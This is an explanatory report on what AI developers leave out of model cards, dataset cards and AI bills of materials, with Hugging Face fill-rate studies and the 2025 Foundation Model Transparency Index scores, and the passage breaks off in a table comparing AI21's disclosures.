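# Selective disclosure in AI documentation: what developers leave blank, why, and which rules could change it

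## What AI documentation schemes ask for and what they let developers skip

AI documentation is the written record that developers publish about a model, a dataset or a finished product. It covers what the thing does, what went into it, how well it performs and where it fails. People who did not build the model often have no other source for this information. A documentation scheme is a list of items to report, called fields, such as training data or energy use. Most schemes are voluntary and leave most of their fields optional, so the developer decides which ones to fill in. Selective disclosure means choosing to report some items and withhold others.

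### Five kinds of document

The best-known scheme, the model card, began as a research proposal, largely from Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) described a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people, instruments or conditions across which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The proposal responded to failures discovered only after release, such as commercial face recognition that worked badly on darker-skinned women, and it mainly called for test results broken down by group. In one of the paper's two worked examples, a card for a smile detector, the breakdown showed that the model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men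 than for other groups.

A model's developer writes its model card. Mitchell and colleagues hoped the cards would be widely read, including by engineers choosing between models, policymakers, and people affected by a model's outputs, who might use a card to seek a remedy. But Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej point out in *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) that in practice the readers are often developers too.

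The original 2018 proposal for model cards lets developers leave some information out. It does not expect a company to reveal proprietary training techniques under "model details". Where training data are proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, it asks only for basic facts, such as how groups of people are distributed in the data. It also acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and doubts that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

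A dataset card does the same job for data. One forerunner is the datasheet for datasets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) says the datasheet is meant for both the people who create a dataset and the people who use it. Anyone who uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, the leading public platform for sharing models and datasets, may add a card. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* guidance only calls it "a good idea" to mention potential biases.

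Large AI companies publish two further documents. A system card is a longer report, mostly on capability and safety tests, that is released with a model and can exceed a hundred pages. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the term. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons. It sets out in advance which dangers the company will test for and what safeguards should follow, and the system card then reports the test results for a particular model. Company staff write both documents for outside researchers, business customers, journalists and regulators. Each company chooses what to cover, subject to legal requirements, which makes omissions harder to notice.

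The AI bill of materials comes from software security. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, so that an organisation can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The AI version adds models, datasets, licences and documentation, in a machine-readable format. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) says that a model card mainly describes a model's behaviour and intended use, while an AI bill of materials organises information about the model's supply chain. Security and compliance teams read it, usually through software.

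Someone other than the developer can write a bill of materials. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's (2026) list of minimum elements for these documents has separate entries for the "SBOM author" and the model's producer, because an outsider can generate the record by running a tool over someone else's model. The list has seven clusters of elements, covering the record itself, the system, its models, its datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Despite the word "minimum", the elements are not mandatory. Two months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers software in general. It sets out the fields a buyer should expect but also creates no new requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, however, does require manufacturers to supply a software bill of materials.

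### Required, recommended and free fields on Hugging Face

Most developers encounter the model card through Hugging Face's template. The platform, which its users call the Hub, held about 2.9 million public models when Erfan and colleagues took their snapshot. A model card there is a text file that starts with a short block of metadata (labelled values that software can read, such as the licence), followed by prose for human readers.

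Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and that developers may leave out sections, though it recommends filling in as many as possible.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing among three roles, which one person may combine. The developer, who runs the training, supplies the training procedure, technical specifications and test results. The "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer, ethicist or rights advocate who studies how technology and society interact, writes about bias and risks. The project organiser covers model details and uses. A lone developer has to fill all three roles, but the template is plainly written for a larger team.

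About a dozen headings in the template are tagged "optional", including downstream use (what happens when others adapt the model), training procedure, societal impact assessment, technical specifications and the names of the card's authors. Developers can skip the untagged headings just as freely. These include licence, funding, out-of-scope use, bias and risks, training data, test results and environmental impact. Hugging Face's guides also apply the tag inconsistently. Funding is untagged in the annotated template but tagged optional in the version that software inserts automatically. Environmental impact is untagged, yet Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* asks for carbon emissions only "if possible".

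The metadata block is stricter about form. According to *Repository Cards*, the reference for Hugging Face's Python library, every model metadata field is optional and empty by default. But if a developer enters a test score in the library's structured format, the score needs five values: the task type, the test dataset's type and name, and the metric's type and value. (Hugging Face has since added a simpler format for scores.) The library also runs the Hub's validation checks when it uploads a card, but a card with almost no metadata can still appear on the platform.

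| Standing | Fields | Consequence of leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| Required of every model | None, including the card itself | None |
| Required once a developer enters a structured test score | Task type, dataset type, dataset name, metric type, metric value | The developer cannot enter the score in that format |
| Recommended, in metadata | Task, library, languages, licence, training datasets, base model, search tags | Users who filter by these values may miss the model |
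| Recommended, in prose | Description, usage examples, technical specifications, test results, limitations and biases | None from the platform |
| Left free | Headings with the "optional" tag, such as downstream use, societal impact and glossary | None |

The last column matters more than the labels. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that metadata fields feed the Hub's search filters and the links on a model's page. A developer who wants users therefore has a reason to fill them in, while a paragraph on limitations doesn't bring the same benefit. The Hub also fills in some missing fields itself. For models built with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, it infers the task from a configuration file, so a value on a model's page is not always one the developer chose to report.

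What readers want only partly matches what the platform rewards. In Hugging Face's user research, three of eight respondents put the model's task or domain first, two put the training data or procedure first, and two put working code first. Complaints in the same body of research included empty cards and missing licence information. Eight people are too few to rank anything, but the licence complaint is notable because the licence is among the easiest fields on the card to fill.

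### Four states of a field

Counting fields as full or empty loses a lot of information. A field can hold substance (information specific to the model), hold boilerplate (standard wording with no specific information), be marked as withheld or unknown, or be left blank without explanation. The invented card below, for a model that sorts customer emails, has all four.

| Field on the card for "ParcelSort" | Entry | State |
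|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Sorts English-language emails to delivery firms into 12 types of complaint. Staff should read any email that mentions an injury. | Substance |
| Test results | 91% correct on 8,000 emails not used in training; 78% on emails of under 20 words. | Substance |
| Limitations | Like all AI models, ParcelSort may make mistakes. Users should exercise appropriate judgement. | Boilerplate |
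| Training data | Withheld. Our contracts with the firms that supplied the emails forbid us to describe them. | Marked as withheld |
| Carbon emitted | Unknown. We did not record energy use during training. | Marked as unknown |
| Results by group of writers | | Silently blank |

A workable test for boilerplate is whether the sentence would fit another model's card just as well. ParcelSort's entry on limitations could appear unchanged on a chess engine's card. Real cards contain such sentences before a developer writes anything. On one automatically generated Hugging Face card, for a model named "test_model", the "Recommendations" entry begins "Users (both direct and downstream) should be made aware of the risks" but doesn't specify any risks.

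Automatically generated text in a model card can still be informative, for example when a stock sentence gives the model's own emissions figure. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found that 542 of the 639 environmental sections in their sample of Hugging Face model cards appeared to come from automated model-building tools, with wording that matched the tools' templates. They welcomed this because the tools track carbon emissions.

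Placeholders are harder to classify. Nearly every other field on the "test_model" card contains "More Information Needed", and developers who start a card on the website can import the same kind of template with one click. Because this text comes from the template and doesn't record a decision by the developer, it makes sense to treat the field as silently blank. A program that only checks whether a field contains text will count it as filled. Erfan and colleagues found this problem in bills of materials, where the description field had content in 99.99% of the records but a meaningful description in 0.22%.

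Marking an item as withheld or unknown takes one line, and several schemes provide for it. The G7 group wants whoever writes a bill of materials to state that a version number is unknown if the producer has not supplied one. CISA lists "Explicitly Identifying Unknown Information" among the elements it revised in 2026. Mitchell and colleagues advised developers who cannot determine a model's risks to note that they considered them and that the risks "remain unknown". Their second worked example, a card for a classifier of toxic comments, describes the training data in general terms and also indicates that the developer is withholding something. The entry begins with "Proprietary", then says the data include comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, with labels from crowdworkers.

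### Why a blank is ambiguous

The last row of the ParcelSort card could be blank for at least four reasons, and the blank looks the same in each case. The developer may never have measured how the model handles emails from people who write English as a second language. It may have found that the model misfiles a third of these emails and kept the figure to itself. It may think the question is irrelevant because it believes a misfiled parcel complaint does little harm. Or the engineer who filled in the card may never have thought about second-language writers, which is fairly likely where no one has the sociotechnic's role.

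In a bill of materials, a field may be blank for a fifth reason, which is that the tool generating the record may have missed what the developer wrote. The intended-use field was empty in all 97,940 records that Erfan and colleagues generated. Yet Hugging Face's template has a section on uses, and Liang and colleagues had earlier analysed the contents of many that developers had filled in. It therefore seems more likely that the software missed these sections than that every developer left them blank. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may influence which fields appear.

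Only the second of ParcelSort's four explanations is selective disclosure in the strict sense, because a developer must have information before it can withhold it. A developer who expects a bad result can choose not to run the test and then truthfully have nothing to report. This falls outside the strict definition, but the reader ends up knowing just as little. Information can also be missing from a model card that has no blank sections. Guidelines on AI ethics often call for mechanisms that keep a model accurate after release, but Puhlfürß and colleagues found that the original model card framework does not mention them, so a developer can fill in all nine sections without addressing the subject.

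Two kinds of rule could reduce the ambiguity. A mandatory minimum requires every covered developer to fill in certain fields. A comply-or-explain rule lets a developer depart from a provision if it says so and gives its reasons. If results by group were mandatory, ParcelSort's developer would have to put something in the last row, but a sentence of boilerplate might pass unless the rule also set a standard for content. Under comply or explain, the developer could write "not tested, because we have no record of customers' first languages", and the reader would at least know which of the four explanations it was offering.

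## Which fields are left blank on Hugging Face

The largest omission on Hugging Face is the model card itself. On 1 October 2022 the platform hosted 74,970 model repositories (the folders that hold a model's files and its card), and Liang and colleagues found a card in 32,111 of them. That is 42.8%, which matches a figure caption in their preprint, although the preprint's main text gives 44.2%. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), gives no percentage. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of those without cards had few users.

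The missing cards affect how to read the percentages below. A fill rate is the share of documents in which a given field has any content, and researchers often calculate it only over existing cards, which leaves out models without one. For example, Liang and colleagues found a fill rate of 17.4% for limitations, which is about 5,600 cards, or 7.5% of all the models on the platform at the time.

### Section by section in 2022

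Developers can choose any headings for a card's sections, so Liang and colleagues used keywords to identify each section's topic. Their software stripped out tables, code, links and images, then searched the headings and the remaining text. A mention of CO2, for instance, marked a section as environmental impact.

| Section | Fill rate, all 32,111 cards | Fill rate, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
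| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Cards for popular models were about as likely as other cards to have a training section, which was common overall, but much more likely to have the other sections. Even so, the software found no limitations section in 61 of the top 100 cards and no evaluation section in 53.

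Many filled training sections did not describe the training data. Liang and colleagues also used a clustering program to group the sentences in each kind of section by topic. Among the 74.3% of cards with a filled training section, 39.5% gave hyperparameters (settings such as the batch size) in that section and only 32.7% described the data. Multiplying 74.3% by 32.7% suggests that about 24% of all cards had a recognisable description of training data there.

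Of the limitations sections that were filled in, about 30% discussed limits of the data, 27% discussed limits of the model, and 11.6% contained a disclaimer, such as a warning against using a medical model for diagnosis. In the top 100 cards, 89.2% of these sections had a disclaimer. Some disclaimers are specific and useful, but others would fit almost any card, so boilerplate may account for part of the popular models' lead in filling out this section.

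The differences between sections were growing. After adjusting for the type of model, Liang and colleagues estimated that the fill rate for training was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the rate for limitations was falling by 0.28 points. The rate for limitations was already so low that it could not have kept falling that fast for long. Evaluation fell by 0.08 points a week. Environmental impact rose very slightly, and automated tools produced most of those sections.

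Manual review of model cards found similar gaps. In July 2022, 21,902 of 55,280 models had non-empty cards. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined a sample of 378 of these cards and found sparse information on ethical considerations, metrics, citation details, caveats and recommendations.

Disclosure rates were much higher in a more recent sample. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 categories, marking each category as detailed, mentioned only or absent. Evaluation metrics, model architecture and computing requirements each appeared in more than 90% of the cards. Safety evaluation appeared in about 65%, bias and fairness in about 60%, out-of-scope uses in about 60%, and interpretability (how far people can explain the model's outputs) in about 20%.

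Mamirov and colleagues' figure for evaluation, more than 90%, is far higher than Liang and colleagues' 15.4%. The samples probably explain most of the gap. Mamirov and colleagues picked 100 cards across model types, sizes and uses, whereas Liang and colleagues counted every card on the platform, where the average card had only 191 words. The methods also differed, because Liang and colleagues' software removed tables, where developers often put test scores. In both studies, technical information appeared more often than information about risk. Mamirov and colleagues also found that cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but seldom described them in detail, a difference that a simple fill rate doesn't capture.

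### Popular datasets and popular models

Popularity made an even bigger difference to dataset cards. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty, so only 30.9% of datasets had any documentation. These datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. The community's template for dataset cards has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for using the data, and additional information. All five had content in 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

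A card can have all five sections and still contain very little about risk. In the same top 100 cards, the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, biases and limitations, took up 2.1% of the text, compared with 36.2% for description and 33.6% for structure. Developers who wrote the considerations section gave it 98 words on average, covering matters such as the low share of female speakers in a speech dataset. Yang and colleagues also found a "usage" section in 33.2% of cards, although the template doesn't ask for one. Developers evidently will write more than a template requires when the information helps people use their uploads.

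Newer evidence suggests that popular models' cards are longer but not much more open about licences, data or results. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) selected 66,909 models from a February 2026 crawl of Hugging Face and compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others, and more code examples and links to source code and papers. The differences in metadata on licences, datasets and structured test scores were all below the researchers' threshold for a small effect.

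The result is limited because Wu and colleagues had already excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed most of the neglected ones. They also checked for licences, datasets and scores only in the metadata, so they missed training data that developers described only in prose. And this kind of comparison can't show whether good cards attract users or users' questions lead to better cards. Liang and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding cards to 42 models, with mixed results.

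### A completeness score with a high floor

The largest recent count, reported by Erfan and colleagues in July 2026, covers 97,940 AI bills of materials, one for each Hugging Face model in their study with more than 100 downloads. They produced the records with a generator from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The generator reads a model's repository, writes the record and scores its completeness out of 100.

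The score has five categories, each with a weight:

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

final score = sum of the category scores × penalty factor

The penalty factor takes off 10% if two or three critical fields are missing and 20% if four or more are. It takes off a further 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing.

| Category | Weight | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage |
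|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 40.00% |
| Basic facts about the component | 20 | 81.75% | 71.50% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 6.00% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 50.00% |

The mean final score of 54.31 probably overstates how complete the documentation is. Based on the last column, a record with the lowest coverage in every category would earn 49.1 points, or 46.6 after a 5% penalty, which is exactly the lowest score that Erfan and colleagues recorded. A model whose developer had written next to nothing could therefore score within eight points of the mean. The differences between models came mainly from the model-card category, whose coverage had a correlation of 0.89 with the final score. The best 269 records reached only 68.7, and many of those were for compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma.

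The 100% for required fields is not evidence that mandates work, because the generator fills in all four fields without asking the model's developer. The fields are the name of the file format, the version of the format's specification, the record's serial number and the record's own version number. They contain nothing that anyone would want to withhold, so the figure doesn't show whether a mandate would get developers to report things they would otherwise leave out. Erfan and colleagues also checked the structure of each record and dropped any that failed to parse, which by itself pushes the figure towards 100%.

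The individual fields are more informative than the score:

| Field | Records with content | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 57,496 | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters | 24,884 | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 211 | 0.2% |
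| Energy consumption | 19 | 0.02% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, performance metrics and eight others | 0 | 0% |

### Missing from the card or missed by the software

The generator caused some of these blanks. Eleven fields, seven of them in the model-card category, had no content in any of the 97,940 records. This suggests that the software missed at least some of what developers wrote, as it probably did with intended use. Performance metrics were blank in every record, yet Erfan and colleagues collected evaluation metrics when they gathered metadata directly from Hugging Face.

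The figure for meaningful descriptions is almost as suspicious, since it implies that only about one model in 460 had one. In Wu and colleagues' sample, even the less popular models' cards had a median length of 234 words, and it is hard to believe that so few of those cards explained what the model was. More likely, the generator inserted a placeholder when it could not find a description in the expected format.

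Other fields seem to reflect what developers wrote. Technical limitations appeared in 49.0% of the records for models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, compared with 7.2% for models with neither. A generator that couldn't read limitations sections would not produce that gap. The generator may still miss many of them, so 16.7% is best read as a minimum. The counts for licences and datasets are probably the most reliable, because Hugging Face stores both as labelled values that software can copy without interpreting prose.

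In the middle of the table, one group of 2,216 models had a paper and a dataset but no licence, and 83.6% of their records had technical limitations, the highest share of any group. That share may be high because the records came from a shared template, in which case it reflects one decision repeated many times.

Comparing a sample of records with the original cards by hand could settle most of these doubts. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 records, but they compared them with the generator's own score reports. That check confirmed that they had copied the scores correctly, but it could not show whether the generator had read the cards correctly.

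### Licences and training data

Estimates of how many models list a licence depend heavily on which models a researcher includes. Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues collected metadata in stages up to March 2025 for *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research*. They found a licence for about a third of models or fewer, and very few models named a dataset or a paper. Erfan and colleagues found a licence for 73.1% of models with more than 100 downloads. Most of the difference is probably because almost half of the models in Suryani and Karmakar's collection had no downloads.

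Weighting by downloads gives a figure much closer to theirs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 17.3% in the period to 2022. That share is high for a field that takes one line to fill in, and a business that uses a model without a licence takes a legal risk.

Longpre and colleagues also have the best evidence on how training data disclosure has changed over time. They used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025 for 851,000 models, but their result on training data comes from 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Paid annotators with a background in computer science examined these models. Where necessary, they checked papers and code repositories as well as the model card, so a developer who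 named the data elsewhere got credit.

| What the developer disclosed about training data | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named datasets that are publicly available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| A detailed list of data that is not available | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The percentages are shares of downloads, and the remainder went to models whose developers gave only a general description, such as "web data". Longpre and colleagues at one point describe the fall from 79.3% to 39% as a fall in models disclosing "any information", but the first row counts only models whose data is both disclosed and public. The share of downloads going to models with at least some information still fell steeply, from about 90% to 57%.

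Two features of the method may exaggerate how far developers' behaviour changed. Because the figures are based on downloads, measured disclosure can fall when users move to more secretive developers, even if no developer changes its habits. The annotators also judged an adapted model only on the data used for the adaptation. A quantised model, which is a compressed copy of an existing one, usually involves no new training data, so it could count as "nothing disclosed" even when the original model's data were public. Quantised models made up almost none of the downloads in the period to 2022, but 12.2% in 2025. If all of them fell into the "nothing" row, they would account for about 12 points of its 33-point rise. Other kinds of adapted model could add to that, but a large part of the rise probably reflects less disclosure about the models people use.

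### Carbon and bias

Carbon emissions are left blank more often than any other field that researchers have studied closely. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) classed 99% of models as having unknown emissions. Only about 75 models had both an emissions figure and the context needed to interpret it.

Three years later the rate was no better. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found Hugging Face's emissions field in only 2,422 of more than two million repositories. Fewer than 200 had further details on energy or emissions in the text of the card. In total, developers disclosed an environmental footprint for less than 0.2% of models, and many disclosures contained errors or conflicted with other sources.

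Outsiders can sometimes estimate a missing carbon figure if the developer names the chips, training hours and region. Training emissions are roughly the hardware's power draw multiplied by the training time and the carbon intensity of the local electricity. Wang and colleagues filled the gaps with typical values and tested their method on models with published totals. After they removed unreliable disclosures and outliers, about 74% of their estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, they estimated 1,010 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, while the published figure was 1,900. Estimation works well enough for totals across thousands of models, but for a single model it is a poor substitute for the developer's own measurement. It also fails when the developer leaves the hardware and location blank.

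There is less evidence on bias. Pepe and colleagues studied how developers document datasets, bias and licences on Hugging Face, and Erfan and colleagues summarise their finding as limited information on all three. Fill rates may also overstate how much the cards disclose about bias. Liang and colleagues found that evaluation sections tended to give a single overall score for each test dataset, without the breakdown by group that model cards were meant to provide. A card like that would have a filled evaluation field but would not have revealed the smile detector's errors on older men.

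### The pattern and the limits of counting

Across these studies, developers most often fill in what helps someone find, run or rebuild a model, such as its architecture, training settings and code examples. They more often leave out its limits, risks and environmental impact. Training data and licences fall in between, and both are now disclosed less often among the models that people download. The order of the fields is more reliable than any single percentage because it is consistent across keyword searches, human reading and automated extraction. The percentages vary widely with the sample and method, and those for evaluation range from 15% to more than 90%.

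Keyword detection can overcount or undercount filled sections. Liang and colleagues' software assigned 89.51% of sections to a category, which they took as a sign that the method was reliable, but some of those labels may be wrong. A sentence stating that a model has "no known limitations" could count as a filled limitations section. Keyword detection is also likely to miss content under unusual headings. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they examined, including 97 for usage information. Yang and colleagues looked for exact matches to the template's headings, so a dataset card with the same content under other headings would have counted as incomplete.

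Language models can grade what a section contains as well as detect that it exists. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models vote on whether each item is detailed, mentioned or absent. It assessed 50 models, including closed ones that are not on Hugging Face, for less than $3 in total. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points on that item. But the group included vision models, and an image classifier has little to report about deception, so some of those points may have been lost on an item that didn't apply. The system can also grade only the documentation its search finds. Agreement among the three language models suggests that the grades are consistent, but all three could mistake the same vague paragraph for a detailed one.

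Counting filled fields cannot show whether the entries are true. The faulty carbon figures that Wang and colleagues found would all raise the fill rate, and so would an unchecked, flattering test score.

Counting blank fields also can't show why they are blank. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers have more reason to restrict access as models become larger and more commercially valuable. That fits the fall in training-data disclosure, but their figures don't rule out other explanations, such as the spread of adapted models.

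The link between popularity and documentation is only weak evidence about why cards are left blank. Thousands of empty cards belong to models and datasets that almost nobody downloads, and neglect is a more plausible explanation for those than concealment. Neglect is less plausible for a large company, which has staff to write documentation and usually has records of what it trained on.

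## What large developers withhold about data, computing power and use

The best evidence on large companies comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4 or Llama, that companies use to build other products. The index scores each developer out of 100 for what it discloses about its flagship model. Its three editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe the latest in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

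### How the index scores a company

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, mainly data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, capabilities, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model, under what policies, and how the company monitors it after release. Each indicator has a sample answer and notes on what earns the point.

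In spring 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to write a report answering every indicator. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers compiled reports on six more that they considered too significant to leave out, using only what those companies had published. They searched by hand and ran an AI agent over the same sources. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. The other ten companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, are absent from the results. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

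Two researchers scored each report separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. All 13 companies then received draft scores and could reply. On average, each company clarified or added to about 19 answers and its score rose by almost 10 points, so a final score partly reflects how much work a company put into the exchange.

A score on the index differs from a fill rate because a developer can fill in a field and earn no points for it. When asked how it acquires data, Google said that it uses "most of these industry methods" and described the kinds of data in general terms. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) records a zero for that answer. Fairly specific answers can also earn no points. According to CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, AI21 said that its training text was 80% English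 and 20% unknown, but lost the point because it did not explain how its internal tool identified languages.

Developers can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information. AI21 answered two questions about licensed data with the same sentence, saying that its contracts forbade it to name its suppliers or disclose what it paid them. It earned the point on payments, where the rules accept a contractual ban, but not the point on suppliers. A developer can also earn the point for energy use without giving a figure if it explains what information it lacks and why. A few indicators depend more on access than on information. To earn the "open weights" point, a company must release its model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and stating clearly that it has not released them is not enough.

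### What companies withheld in 2025

The mean score was 40.69. IBM's 95 was the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
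| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |

Wan and colleagues give lower 2025 scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) in some places, but only the scores in the table are consistent with the reported mean.

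The averages by topic depend heavily on IBM and Writer, which disclosed a great deal on subjects where most other companies disclosed almost nothing.

| Topic | Mean of all 13 companies | Mean without IBM and Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 5% |
| Usage data | 25% | 13% |
| Computing power | 26% | 12% |
| Impact | 29% | 18% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 22% |
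| Risks | 32% | 25% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 36% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 67% |
| Release | 69% | 65% |
| Safeguards for customers and outside developers | 75% | 71% |

The index scores companies on whether they disclose five things about their training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and enough detail for someone else to reassemble it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on all five. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses, although the press has reported licensing deals involving several AI companies.

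Nine companies named the owner of the computers they trained on, which was often the company itself. Only IBM and Writer said how much computing power, energy and water their final training runs used. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and the other ten companies disclosed nothing about environmental impact. According to outside estimates, the developers that disclose the least about computing power probably trained the models that needed the most.

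IBM and Writer were also the only companies to say what their models cost to build. IBM reported about $10 million and Writer $7–8 million. Those are small sums in an industry where developers invest billions, so the two companies may have had less to lose by publishing them.

No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic came closest to describing use, with an analysis of a million consumer conversations and studies of the economic tasks people do with Claude. Writer scored 100% on usage data, even though that topic includes an indicator for the amount of usage. It probably earned that point by stating that its customers hold the information. Wan and colleagues note that Writer and IBM say they lack key data from the businesses that deploy their models.

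The seven "Impact" indicators cover the main products that use the model, monthly users, the split between consumers and businesses, the largest business customers and government contracts, and whether the company has published an assessment of the model's benefits. None measures an effect on jobs, wages or prices. Low scores on this topic mean that outsiders lack the basic facts about who uses a model, which they would need to study its economic effects.

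Test results are easier to find. Twelve companies published capability results when they released their models, but only four published risk results. Only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests. No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the share of the test material that also appears in the training data. A model trained on the test questions may be repeating memorized answers, so without this figure readers can't tell how much of a high score reflects ability. As with other blanks, it is unclear why companies leave this out.

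At the other extreme, every company published its terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. Customers need these documents, and terms of use also help a company defend itself in court. As on Hugging Face, developers disclose the most where it helps people use the model.

Developers acknowledge many of the blanks in the index. Anthropic used the same standard sentence for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Amazon said that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google said the same for 30. Google sometimes added a specific reason, such as the risk that exact computing figures would help competitors work out its methods.

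### How much of the fall since 2024 is real

The index's mean score fell from 58 to 41 in the 2025 results, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. The index's team nonetheless announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025).

The average score fell about 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and about 11 of those points came from a change in which companies were included. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell six points, from 55.3 to 49.2. Five developers from the 2024 edition are missing from the 2025 one, including Microsoft, Stability AI and the group behind the StarCoder model, which had the top score in 2024. Those five had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

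The remaining six points partly reflect who wrote the reports. All 14 developers wrote their own reports in 2024, and many included information they had never published before. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) calculated that these new disclosures raised the average score by 14.2 points. Anthropic and Mistral did not write reports in 2025, so the researchers relied mainly on information that was already public. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, about two-thirds of the nine companies' combined net loss.

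The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times fell slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the scores of AI21, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all fell, by an average of 12 points.

Stricter questions may explain part of those losses. Of the 100 indicators, nine are unchanged since 2024, 55 are new, and the other 36 were made by reworking, merging or splitting older ones. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a broad description of what its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A few changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Wan and colleagues do not report how the 2024 answers would have scored under the new rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

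Some companies answered a question in 2024 but declined to answer essentially the same one in 2025. This is the clearest evidence that developers now withhold information they used to disclose, and AI21 is the best-documented case.

| Item | AI21's answer in 2024, for Jurassic-2 | AI21's answer in 2025, for Jamba 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | The size of the model instead |
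| Computing power for training | 6 × 10²³ operations | "Not Disclosed" |
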